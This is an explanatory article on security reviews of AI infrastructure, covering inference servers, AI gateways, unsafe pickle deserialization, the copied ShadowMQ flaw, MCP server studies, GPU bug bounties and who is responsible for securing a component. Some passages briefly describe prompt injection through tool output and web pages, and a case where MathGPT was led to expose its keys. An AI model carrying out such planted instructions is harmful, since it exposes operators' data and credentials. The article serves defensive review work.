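# Security review of AI infrastructure components

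## What AI infrastructure components are and what a security review covers

An AI infrastructure component is a separately made piece of software, firmware or hardware that people use to build, run or connect an AI model. Few organisations make these components themselves. A company that wants an AI assistant for its staff usually assembles one from open-source packages, downloaded models and purchased hardware, and each package depends on further packages. A security review is any deliberate check of a component for security flaws, from an hour with a checklist to months of specialists reading code. Many components come into wide use before anyone has reviewed them, and people in the field disagree about who should review them and how.

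### One request through a company's system

A claims handler at an insurance company might ask an AI assistant whether a customer has claimed for water damage before. The question goes first to the application, the web program that checks the handler's login, stores the conversation and adds standing instructions for the model. An attacker who takes over the application can read the stored conversations and act as any logged-in user.

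The application sends the question to an AI gateway, software that passes an organisation's requests to many model providers and usually holds the keys to all of them. Companies use gateways to set budgets, switch models and keep logs in one place. This also makes the gateway one of the worst components to have compromised, because an attacker who controls it gets every provider key it holds and can read each prompt and answer passing through.

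This question concerns a customer's private file, so the gateway routes it to an inference server on the company's own machines. An inference server is software that loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. Well-known examples are vLLM, TorchServe and NVIDIA's Triton. The server holds the model's weights in memory, along with the prompts of everyone using it at that moment. An attacker who gains remote code execution on the server (the ability to run code of their choice on it over a network) gets the weights and prompts, plus a foothold inside the company's network.

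The server loaded the model from a file when it started. A model file consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, and usually comes with settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The company probably downloaded the file from a registry, a public service that distributes components, such as Hugging Face for models or PyPI for Python packages. Tampered weights can produce wrong answers. Some file formats can also contain code, which runs with all the server's permissions as soon as the server loads the file.

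The customer's history is not in the model's weights, so the model outputs a request for a database lookup. The request is carried out by an MCP server, a program that gives an AI model access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The server needs a password for the claims database, and an attacker who controls the server can use whatever that password opens. The attacker can also plant instructions in the text the server returns, which goes straight into the model's input. This is called prompt injection. Both risks also apply to agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that add an ability to an AI agent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous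 in an agent with permission to write to a database. A reviewer therefore needs to check what the operator has allowed a component to access, as well as read its code.

The hardware is the lowest layer. The inference server normally runs in a container, an isolated set of files and processes that still shares the machine's operating-system kernel with other containers. To give the container access to a GPU, the graphics processor that does the model's arithmetic, the operator uses a tool such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. A flaw in that tool can let code escape the container onto the host machine, where other teams' or customers' containers run. Even without a flaw, isolation is limited. In its public bug bounty rules, NVIDIA treats it as normal that a container with a GPU can see GPU readings and process numbers from the host, and disclaims any isolation of GPU state between containers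 that have access to the device.

The driver, which passes commands from the operating system to the GPU, runs with kernel privileges, so an attacker who controls the driver controls the machine. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes a 2026 update that fixed 14 driver flaws. The worst was a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and it could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Firmware is lower-level software stored in the devices themselves, including the GPU and the small controller that administrators use to restart a server remotely. An attacker who replaces firmware can keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled.

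Attackers can move between these layers. *SoK* (2024), a survey of threats to compound AI systems, describes an attack that starts with a malicious prompt. The prompt triggers a bug in a software library, and the bug makes the machine access the same rows of memory repeatedly, which flips bits in neighbouring rows (an effect called Rowhammer). If those rows hold the model's weights, the model starts to give wrong answers even though nobody has changed the model file. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows why a system can be vulnerable even when each component passes review on its own.

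### The flaws a first review looks for

A reviewer usually starts from the trust boundaries, the points in a system where nobody should assume that incoming data or users are safe. The claims handler's question crosses one when it enters the application, and the database's reply crosses another on its way back to the model. The reviewer tests each crossing for a fairly short list of long-known mistakes.

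A security review of AI infrastructure components looks for long-known coding mistakes because developers still make them. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories mentioning language-model components, which GitHub, the code-hosting service, published between January 2025 and January 2026. Code injection was the most common flaw, with 24 advisories, followed by unsafe deserialization and command injection with 22 each. The researchers found no new class of coding flaw specific to language models.

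Missing authentication is the simplest of these mistakes. The component accepts requests from anyone who can reach it over the network, often because its developers expected it to run on a private network and somebody later connected it to a public one. A reviewer lists every address at which the component accepts requests and tries each without a password. Missing authorization is a related mistake, in which the component checks who a user is but not what that user may do. *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), from the security company Kaspersky, lists weak access control and faulty authentication among the main problems in AI software.

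Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding stored or received data into program objects in a way that lets the data run code. The standard example in AI is Python's pickle format, in which researchers have long saved their models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as putting a number on a stack or gathering the last few items into a list. But one kind fetches a function by name from any Python module on the machine, and another calls that function with arguments from the stack. Pickle needs this ability because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that constructs it, but the format doesn't limit the choice to constructors. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it during loading, before the program has received any object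 it could inspect. The weights may be intact and the model may work normally afterwards.

A reviewer searches the code for every place where it loads a pickle and checks where the bytes come from. Files from strangers and messages from the network are both dangerous sources. Shifat and colleagues' examples of the network case include an unsafe-deserialization advisory for vLLM. The cleanest remedy is a format that holds only numbers and labels, such as safetensors. A loader that permits only a short list of functions also helps, as long as none of those functions is dangerous.

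A review also covers commands and file paths built from unchecked input. If a component pastes outside text into a system command or database query, an attacker can supply text that ends the intended command and begins another. An attacker can also repeat the symbols for "go up one folder" in a file name until the path leads out of the permitted directory. The dangerous text may also come from a language model. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights from theft, cites MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. An attacker worded a question so that the resulting code accessed the application's environment variables, where programs commonly keep their keys.

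Many AI components also fetch content on request, such as a web page to summarise or an image to describe. If a component does not restrict which addresses it fetches from, an attacker can make it request one inside the company's network that outsiders cannot reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery. A common target is the internal address where cloud providers issue temporary credentials to their customers' machines.

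The last item on the list is exposed secrets, which include keys left in source code, logs or container images, and links that grant too much access. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, through an access token that gave more access than its owner intended.

A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE, which is a public identifier, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under a common formula called CVSS. Scores of 7.0 and above are high, and those of 9.0 and above are critical. For example, AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes CVE-2024-36353, a flaw through which one program on a GPU could read values that another had left in memory. It scores 6.5, or medium, because the attacker needs an ordinary account on the same machine but no special skill or help from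 a user, and because the loss of confidentiality is high but nothing is altered or interrupted. That score seems fair for a private workstation. But on a server that rents one GPU to several customers, every other customer has such an account, so an operator might reasonably treat the flaw as more serious than its score.

### Honest mistakes, malicious code and hijacked releases

Everything on that list can arise in code written in good faith. RAND's examples of unintentional flaws include ShellTorch, which let attackers run code on TorchServe, and four critical vulnerabilities found in January 2024 in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects. Someone who reads the source code carefully has a fair chance of finding flaws like these, and the maintainers will normally want to fix them.

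Searching for malicious code is different from searching for coding mistakes, because a package written to do harm may contain none. Attackers often publish such packages under names one typing error away from that of a popular package. In 2022, a package on PyPI watched the user's clipboard and replaced any of the user's cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's. The reviewer has to ask who published a package, what it contacts and why it needs to run anything during installation.

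In a hijacked release, attackers get their code into a component that users already trust. RAND describes how attackers did this to PyTorch-nightly, the preview version of a leading machine-learning framework. A malicious package on PyPI replaced a genuine dependency called torchtriton and took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Google names a group called TeamPCP among the supply-chain attackers that have since turned to AI, and the AI gateway LiteLLM is the best-known case. PyTorch's own source code could have passed any review, because the attack came in through the release pipeline, the automated steps that build, sign and publish a new version. The useful checks are therefore on that pipeline. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list signed files and reproducible builds, which let an outsider confirm that a published package comes from the published source.

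### Kinds of review, from cheap to expensive

A checklist takes the least effort. It covers questions such as whether the service requires a login by default, whether it loads pickle files, and whether the project has an address for reporting flaws. A reviewer can answer these in an afternoon and will catch gross omissions, but confirming that the service requires a login doesn't show that the login works.

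A threat model is a written account of what a component must protect, from whom, and under what assumptions. AMD includes a short one in its bounty rules for Bootgen, a tool that prepares start-up software for some of its chips. It assumes a trusted development environment and covers only whether the output faithfully matches the inputs and signing material. Customers are responsible for keeping secrets confidential and managing keys. Scanning the code would not reveal this division of responsibility. Checking whether the code meets the threat model is a separate task.

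Scans are easy to repeat, so operators can run them at every release. A scanner is a program that searches code, files or running services for signs of known kinds of flaw or malware. Some scanners compare a bill of materials, the machine-readable list of a system's components, with the public list of CVEs. Others look for suspicious function names inside pickle files. A clean scan means that the scanner found none of the known signs. A hit can also be less informative than it seems. Shifat and colleagues discuss an advisory for spacy-llm, a language-processing package, that is correctly labeled as code injection. The attack runs through prompt templates and model-generated text, but the label cannot record that detail, so someone sorting alerts by label could not tell whether their own system is exposed to the same kind of attack.

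A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. For its CUDA programming tools, NVIDIA requires proof that a bug gives the attacker higher privileges, not just that it causes a crash, so an accepted report is strong evidence of a real flaw. A shortage of reports is very weak evidence that a component is secure. AMD and Intel, for example, both require researchers to find their own equipment, which can be an obstacle when the equipment is a data-centre GPU. Invalid reports can also overwhelm a bounty. Arm has stopped taking new reports to its Trusted Firmware bounty, citing a large rise in invalid submissions with the growth of AI-assisted bug hunting, and expects to finish reviewing the programme in 2027.

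An audit is a time-limited examination by security specialists that ends in a written report. Auditors can follow a request across several components and notice when two tolerable weaknesses combine into a serious one, which scanners rarely do. Their findings apply only to the version they examined and the agreed scope, so if the client excluded the installer, the report provides no evidence about the installer's security.

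Formal proof has traditionally taken the most work of any review method. A formal proof shows mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits. For example, it can show that no model file can make the loader write outside its own memory. The property is guaranteed as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A proof about memory offers no protection if the server lacks a password, and neither a proof nor an audit of the source code helps a user who installs a hijacked release.

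### RAND's warning of 2024 and the GPU bounties

Few attacks on AI infrastructure had become public when RAND published its report, but RAND warned against taking this as reassurance. It argued that a young field is probably more vulnerable than an established one because fast development leads to compromises on security. It cited unaudited firmware dependencies and GPU drivers as examples. Researchers kept reporting severe flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate, and according to RAND, no public bounty programme existed for them. RAND based its warning on literature and interviews with 32 experts, most of whom thought the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

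RAND was right about bug bounties at NVIDIA, the company that mattered most, but too sweeping about the industry. An older NVIDIA page states that the company "currently does not have a bug bounty program". However, Intel opened its program to the public in 2018, according to its *Bug Bounty Program* page, and graphics products are eligible under the current rules.

All four big chip designers with published schemes now have public programmes that cover GPU software, but the coverage has odd gaps. Arm (2025) opened its bounty for drivers and firmware to everyone on 1 July 2025, but it covers Mali GPUs, which are used mostly in phones. Intel pays up to $100,000 for hardware flaws but only up to $10,000 for software flaws, including those in drivers. AMD's rules in spring 2026 offered up to $30,000 and covered the Radeon RX 9000 series of consumer graphics cards. They did not list the Instinct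 GPUs that AMD sells to data centres, even though AMD (2026) had published graphics-driver vulnerabilities affecting several Instinct models that February.

*Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced private bounties for invited researchers and an unpaid reporting channel for everyone else. By late November 2026 NVIDIA also had a public bounty, with payments of up to $15,000, for the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit. The public bounty covers the CUDA driver's programming interfaces at the lowest rate, up to $5,000, but does not cover the display driver, where NVIDIA had to fix those 14 flaws. Researchers can still report further flaws in the display driver through NVIDIA's disclosure programme, which covers every product but pays nothing. The gap that RAND named has therefore narrowed, but it remains open for the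 drivers of data-centre GPUs. Arm, AMD and Intel all offer bounties for firmware, but these do not amount to an audit of it.

### How many flaws people are finding

Counts of vulnerabilities in AI components have risen steeply, though the counts differ. The longest series comes from the security company Trend Micro. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (March 2026), Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues sorted 330,239 CVEs with a keyword filter and then a language model. They classed 2,130 CVEs from 2025 as AI-related, up 34.6% from the year before, while all CVEs rose 17.9%. Kaspersky counts flaws in "AI and LLM services", using a database that combines CVEs with a Russian government list and GitHub's advisories. Greig (2026), in The Record, reports Google's figures for all kinds of software.

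| Count | What it covers | Period | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | AI-related CVEs, including GPU drivers | 2025 | 2,130 | up 34.6% on 2024 |
| Kaspersky | Flaws in AI and LLM services | April to June 2026 | 935 | ten times October to December 2025 |
| Google, as Greig reports | All vulnerability disclosures | August 2026 | 10,740 | up from 5,045 in January |

The tenfold rise Kaspersky reported implies only about 90 flaws in the last quarter of 2025, whereas Girnus and colleagues' total for that year averages more than 500 a quarter. Much of the difference is probably scope, since GPU software and hardware make up about half of Trend Micro's whole collection since 2018. Critical flaws grew more slowly than the total. Kaspersky recorded 119 of them in the second quarter of 2026, almost five times the figure at the end of 2025, so their share fell from roughly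 a quarter to an eighth. Some of the increase is not specific to AI components, since disclosures of all kinds doubled within eight months as researchers took up AI tools for finding bugs.

Girnus and colleagues think the counts support RAND's guess that newer components are less secure. They rate 45.1% of flaws in language-model tools and 38.2% of those in MCP servers as high or critical, against 18% for GPUs and other AI hardware. But these percentages count unscored flaws as not severe, and nearly half of the flaws in the collection have no score. If GPU flaws go unscored more often than the rest, part of the contrast disappears. Some flaws are also in the wrong category. Of the 102 CVEs listed for MCP servers, 95 are from 2025, none are from 2024, and the other seven are from years before the protocol existed.

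The counts also depend heavily on who is looking for vulnerabilities. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute solely to Google beginning systematic audits of its machine-learning framework, TensorFlow.

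## Why components spread before anyone has checked them

Google had the money and staff to go back and audit TensorFlow years after its release. Most other components are released without a security review and never get one later. People in the field blame copied code, research prototypes used in production, competition, tiny teams and misplaced trust in popular projects. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and copying is the best documented because one security company kept finding the same flaw in inference servers from late 2024 onwards.

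### ShadowMQ

A large model often runs as several processes spread over several machines, and the processes must constantly exchange messages. Many inference servers handle this with PyZMQ, the Python version of the ZeroMQ messaging library. PyZMQ includes a convenience method, `recv_pyobj`, that uses pickle to turn whatever arrives on a network connection into a Python object. Unpickling can run code, so anyone who can send a message to that connection can take over the server.

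Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running applications, noticed the method in Llama Stack, a framework Meta introduced in July 2024 for building applications on its Llama models. The flaw was in the inference code that Llama Stack used by default. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, the company reported the flaw on 29 September, and Meta published a fix on 10 October that replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. Meta scored its severity at 6.3 (medium), while the security company Snyk scored it at 9.3 (critical).

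Oligo's researchers then searched other inference servers for the same pattern. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes what they found and names the pattern.

| Component | Evidence of copying | State by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | None given | Fixed in October 2024 with JSON |
| vLLM | Source of SGLang's code | Safe new engine by default; old engine left as it was |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | None given | Fixed in May 2025 by authenticating messages |
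| Modular Max Server | Borrowed logic from vLLM and SGLang | Fixed in June 2025 with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | File begins "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | Not fixed |

SGLang's developers clearly copied code from vLLM, which they credited at the top of the vulnerable file. Lumelsky also traces Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang. For Meta and NVIDIA, however, the article shows only that their developers made the same mistake, which they could have done independently.

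PyZMQ's own documentation is a likely common source. An older version of its page on sending objects had no security warning, and one of its examples unpickled data straight from the network. The page cautioned only that the built-in methods were for convenience and that developers who cared about performance should write their own. Lumelsky's explanation that in open-source AI "performance is king" doesn't fit this well, because developers who used `recv_pyobj` had picked the easy option over the fast one. Haste explains their choice better than a desire for fast code.

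Lincoln Loop's *Playing with Pickle Security* quotes a warning from Python's documentation: "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." It then asks how many developers consult the official page each time they use a module. A developer calling `recv_pyobj` had even less reason to consult it, since the method's name does not contain the word "pickle".

When Oligo raised the matter, PyZMQ's maintainer agreed that the usage was unsafe but said that Meta, not the library, had chosen to run it on an open connection. The maintainers then rewrote the documentation to warn that calling the method means trusting incoming messages with "full arbitrary code execution", and to recommend HMAC, a short code that the receiver computes from the message and a secret key to reject messages from anyone without the key. The old unsafe example worked, but the signed example on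 PyZMQ's newer page fails as printed because it misspells the name of an imported module.

A short review could have caught the flaw in any of these projects if the reviewer's search for pickle included methods that call it indirectly. The best time for one was before vLLM published the affected code, because SGLang's developers would then have had a safer file to copy. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 29 affected vLLM versions, from 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1. Another good time was when SGLang's developers adapted the file. A note that code comes from another project is a good reason to review it, since perhaps nobody on the new team has thought about why each line is there.

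Simple checks don't work on copied code. A file copied from vLLM into SGLang has no package name or version that a scanner can match to a CVE, so scanners don't alert SGLang's users when a vulnerability is reported in vLLM. A software bill of materials also omits the file unless somebody adds it by hand.

Even if someone had found the line, the maintainers might not have changed it. NIST's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the vLLM entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes a much less dramatic flaw than Lumelsky does. The flaw affects only certain deployments that spread one model over several machines, and only with the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. In those deployments, the secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker must already control the primary machine or redirect traffic inside the network.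 The maintainers judged the setup uncommon and the repair "fairly invasive", so they decided not to fix the old engine and told users to keep it on a secure network. Lumelsky counts this as a fix because the new engine is safe.

A reviewer who raised the problem in 2024 might have got much the same reply about secure networks. The unsafe code would then have stayed in the file for SGLang's developers to copy, with no mention of the assumption that made it tolerable. To stop the spread, the reviewer would have had to persuade vLLM's developers to remove the code, or at least to write the assumption beside it.

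### Prototypes, haste and small teams

vLLM and SGLang both grew out of university research, and Sarathi-Serve is still a research framework. Unpickling messages is reasonable in a laboratory where one group controls every machine. The trouble starts when other people run the code somewhere else, and with AI that happens quickly. SGLang's project page names xAI, LinkedIn, Oracle Cloud and Google Cloud among its adopters, and Lumelsky reproduced the list while the project's fixes were still incomplete. A list like this doesn't show that any of those companies ran the vulnerable configuration. It does show how far a research project can travel without anyone first rewriting it for hostile networks.

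The evidence that competition is to blame is mostly expert opinion. RAND thought that fast development led to compromises on security, and Lumelsky, who finds security bugs, says much the same. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) states that the market's drive for new AI features often outpaces security readiness. None of them compares projects under more and less competitive pressure. Outsiders found a serious flaw in Llama Stack's default setup less than three months after its release. This is consistent with competition causing the problem, but it could equally mean that good researchers were paying attention.

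Small teams may also be a cause, since a developer working alone has no colleague to review their code. *Stars Don't Save You*, a study of MCP servers by Trend Micro's TrendAI research group, profiles a developer who had published more than 40 of them for cryptocurrency trading. TrendAI found 101 security issues in 13 of these servers. In one, a malicious news item could have run code on the server that fetched it. TrendAI also found 87 issues in six servers that another lone developer made for office documents and terminal access.

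But the same list of worst offenders includes a commercial vendor with 77 issues in seven servers. The servers are meant to connect AI models to companies' financial, personnel and identity systems, and some allowed database injection or let anyone query the directory of staff accounts. Meta and NVIDIA, which each have thousands of engineers, shipped the ShadowMQ pattern. More staff doesn't help unless someone is assigned to review the code for security flaws.

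### Parts that arrive without a decision

When a company buys software, its procurement department can ask the seller for an audit report before paying. Open-source components are free and install with one command, so an engineer can start using one without going through procurement. It is hard to measure how often this happens because it leaves no purchase record. Some components also automate decisions that the engineer would otherwise make. In one online discussion, a user of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, complained that its automatic downloads were a "security hole" through which a trojan could arrive.

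In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and read each one's list of required Python libraries. The applications listed 6,089 libraries, counting different versions separately. The researchers then traced the dependencies of those libraries until they reached packages that need nothing else. This added 2,773 libraries that no application had listed, almost a third of the total of 8,862. Public databases listed 1,229 known vulnerabilities across all of these libraries.

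Those figures overstate the danger because a vulnerable function is harmless to an application that never calls it, and the researchers did not test whether the applications made those calls. Developers also know less about what they are running than the figures suggest. Libraries are listed in a standard file, but only 2,008 of the applications stated which models they used, and just 308 directly mentioned a dataset. For the rest, a reviewer would have had to guess which models and datasets were used before checking where they came from.

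An unnoticed dependency can do harm when attackers hijack its releases. Attackers once published versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Developers of projects that used the package, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, had to work out from strange activity in their own software that a dependency had changed.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) use that incident in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* to argue that developers' discussions reveal problems before official databases do. They gathered about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, and trained a small language model to find those about security. The model selected most of the final set of 312,868 posts. They then took a random sample, discarded 116 posts unrelated to security, and read the remaining 753 closely. They sorted the problems into 32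 types and the proposed fixes into 24.

| Where the problem lies | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools, packages and services | 339 | 289 |
| The model | 164 | 33 |
| The data | 77 | 6 |

The most frequent complaint about outside packages was that they were outdated and had known vulnerabilities. The usual remedy was to upgrade, replace or remove them. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times, often with advice to switch to safetensors. For problems in the model itself, developers mostly adjusted the prompt or filtered the output, which leaves the weakness in the model. More thorough protections, such as running code in a sandbox, also came up, but few projects adopted them because they were complex.

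Nguyen and colleagues define security very broadly. Their largest category, with 325 entries, is incompatible software, and many of those posts describe a program that crashed. They include these posts because a crash makes a service unavailable, though a security team would probably send most of them to someone else. The total of 312,868 discussions is therefore not a count of reported vulnerabilities, and it is less alarming than it first appears that only 320 were linked to a CVE. The contrast between the rows of the table is more robust. Developers know how to replace a bad package but have very little to offer when the problem is in the model or its training data.

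### Popular MCP servers

Users who can't review a component often look at how many other people use it. GitHub lets users mark a project with a star, and a project with thousands of stars seems like one that somebody must have checked. TrendAI's researchers tested this assumption on MCP servers. They already had results from an AI-based security analysis of open-source servers, and people had verified a random selection of those results. Between November 2025 and March 2026, they collected information from four directories and matched it to the results, which gave them 9,695 servers.

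The analysis flagged 5,832 of the servers. TrendAI set aside 3,573 whose only issue was missing authentication. The remaining 2,259, or 23% of all the servers analyzed, had 4,982 issues between them. Missing authentication still accounted for 2,054 of these, because the researchers counted it when a server also had another issue. The next most common issues were access to arbitrary files (880), denial of service (490) and command injection (476).

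The researchers grouped the servers by stars, from none to 50 or more, and compared the average number of issues per server. They report no significant difference between groups. The number of commits, or recorded changes to the code, made little difference either, except that projects with no commits had the highest average. Most of those were copies of other projects and had inherited the originals' flaws. Servers that a directory had marked as verified did about as badly as the others.

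TrendAI concludes that popularity is not a reliable sign of safety, which is a sound warning to someone about to install a server. The researchers found a project with more than 100 stars that passed its input directly to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. Even a ten-minute review should catch that, but evidently nobody who starred the project had stopped it.

The article doesn't give enough evidence for its broader claim that there is little correlation between popularity and safety. It gives no figures for the averages and no statistical test. The averages may also cover only servers already affected by security issues, since the article introduces the comparison that way. If 10% of popular servers and 40% of obscure ones had flaws, and each flawed server had two, the average among flawed servers would be the same in both groups, even though a user would be four times as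 likely to pick a flawed server from the obscure group. TrendAI could settle the point by publishing the share of servers with flaws at each level of popularity.

Popular servers also tend to do more, and a bigger program has more places for mistakes, so a popular server with as many issues as a less popular one could still have better code. All the figures depend on how often the automated analysis was wrong, which may vary with the size of a project. TrendAI sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion that users cannot rely on free signals.

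A flaw in a server with 80,000 stars exposes far more people than the same flaw in a server with none. Reviewers who have time for only a few components should therefore start with the popular ones, whether or not those are safer on average.

### Code that a model wrote

Lumelsky suggests that AI coding tools help spread flaws like ShadowMQ because they repeat common examples, safe or not. This is plausible. If thousands of public files unpickle network messages, a model trained on them may well suggest doing the same. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) reports an experiment that points the other way. It showed language models a single example of code, in either a vulnerable or a repaired version, and found that the flaw mostly did not appear in what they then wrote.

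This weakens the idea that a coding assistant will copy a flaw from the project it is working on. It is less relevant to Lumelsky's mechanism, in which the model has seen the bad pattern many times during training and nobody has shown it an example. Field data can't settle the matter either. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined AI-written code in public GitHub repositories, but notes that isolating the cause of the weaknesses would take controlled experiments in which people and models write code for the same tasks. People may use AI more for quick projects that would have been insecure anyway.

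The more worrying possibility is that developers publish AI-written code without reading it. A tool that writes a working MCP server in minutes removes the main limit on how many one person can release, but reading the code properly still takes hours unless a machine does that too. The developer with more than 40 cryptocurrency servers could be an example, but TrendAI doesn't say how that code was written. The argument for this cause is good, but so far there are hardly any measurements to support it.

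### What organisations say they check

If makers don't review components, the organisations that deploy them still could. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey of security leaders and executives, published in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), 37% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. A year later the figure was 64%. Of all respondents in the later survey, 40% said their organisation reviewed its tools periodically and 24% said it did so once.

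The two surveys did not follow the same group of organisations. The first had 321 qualified respondents. The second had 804 from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 27-point rise in samples this large, but a change in who answered could account for part of it. The Forum does not publish a comparison limited to people who took part both times.

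The answer would be hard to interpret even if the sample were representative. The World Economic Forum asked a yes-or-no question about having "a process in place". A firm can truthfully say yes whether it sends suppliers a one-page form or pays specialists to read source code. Respondents may also have taken "AI tools" to mean chatbots and office assistants. Only an unusually thorough process would cover the messaging library inside an inference server that an engineer installed last week. Many respondents also run the processes they were describing.

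The negative answers are more informative because security chiefs have little reason to invent a failing. In the 2026 edition, 36% of respondents said no such process existed. The true share is likely higher, since people who answer cybersecurity surveys probably work for organisations that take security more seriously than most. The survey is decent evidence that a large minority of organisations check nothing before they deploy AI tools, though it only weakly supports the idea that the majority check anything in depth.

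### Earlier young software

Nearly everything so far could describe new software in general, and databases went through a similar phase. MongoDB, first released in 2009, for years accepted connections from any network address and required no password unless the operator changed the settings. This made it easy for developers to try on a laptop, but on a public server it left the data open to anyone. The company adopted a safer setting in its official Linux packages in 2014, but many older installations stayed open. In early 2017 attackers deleted the contents of tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases and left ransom notes. The company did not make the safer setting standard in every version until the end of that year.

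AI components repeat older software's mistakes, both in how they are configured and in how they are coded. ComfyUI has an option to accept connections from other machines, and one discussion that Nguyen and colleagues read describes users who switched it on without realising that this opened their machines to the whole internet. Mature software has security problems too. Shifat and colleagues cite a study by Alfadel and colleagues of 698 Python packages, in which vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface and more than half had no fix when they became public.

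So the rival explanation accounts for most of the gap. Developers of new software put convenience first and assume the network is friendly until somebody attacks. This accounts less well for attacks that go through a language model. Shifat and colleagues classified 100 of their advisories by how an attack would unfold, using a standard list of risks for language-model applications. The most common label was supply-chain risk, at 44%, which can affect any software. But 20% involved a model with more freedom to act than it needed, and 18% involved prompt injection. An attacker can put instructions in a web page or document that a user asks an AI agent to read, and no firewall setting will keep them out. Attacks on exposed MongoDB servers required the attacker to send the server a command.

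The remedies differ too. MongoDB's developers could correct a bad default because they knew which setting to change. Nguyen and colleagues' six solutions for 77 data problems suggest that developers often have no such setting when the weakness is in what a model has learned.

The number of authors also makes mistakes more likely to recur. MongoDB was one product from one company, which could learn from its mistakes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared in November 2024, and within about sixteen months TrendAI had matched 9,695 servers to its results. Individuals who had probably never handled a vulnerability report wrote many of them. Official development kits with safer defaults could prevent some mistakes. Still, each new kind of component attracts new authors, and someone publishing a first MCP server doesn't benefit from what vLLM's maintainers learned about pickle.

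## Whether the maker or the operator must secure a component

vLLM's maintainers left unsafe code in their old engine and told users to keep it on a secure network. They assumed that a maker may build a component for a trusted network and that whoever deploys it must provide that network. Others have long argued that a component with unsafe default settings is itself unsafe, so its maker must review it and ship it with access closed by default.

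The main argument for putting the duty on makers is that a maker can protect every later installation by changing a default once. If the maker doesn't change it, thousands of operators must each notice the problem, and many have no security staff. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 internet-exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key, which exposed the provider keys stored inside. LiteLLM's developers could end this by making the gateway refuse to start with that key.

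One argument for making operators responsible is that makers can't know where a component will run or what data it will give access to. Another is that login code can have flaws of its own. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a database injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys, and then a second flaw that let requests without a key reach management pages in some deployments. Most attackers couldn't have exploited either flaw if only the operator's own applications could reach the gateway. Isolation also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Some components exist to run code on request, so anyone who gets past the login can run whatever code they like.

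### Ray

Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale, is one such component. It spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Users submit code as jobs, and Ray runs it. In 2023 Ray had no login, so it accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it over the network.

The security company Bishop Fox reported this to Anyscale as a vulnerability. Its consultant Berenice Flores Garcia, whom TechTarget quotes, warned that outsiders could submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information and take over the cluster's machines. On a cloud service, outsiders could also obtain highly privileged credentials for the customer's account, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8.

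Anyscale replied on 30 November 2023 in *Update on Ray CVEs*. It had already fixed four of the five bugs that researchers had reported, but it refused to call the missing login a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Ray's purpose is to run arbitrary code for its users. Anyone who can send requests to its dashboard can already run code, so a bug that lets them do so gives them no new ability. Anyscale concluded that the security boundary lies outside the cluster and that operators must keep untrusted machines away from it. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect the isolation they needed. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

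This argument works for people who are supposed to be inside the boundary. It works badly for a stranger who reaches the dashboard through a misconfigured firewall, because a login would keep that person from taking complete control. Anyscale also predicted that users with a login would become careless about isolation, but it said less about whether users without one would be careful.

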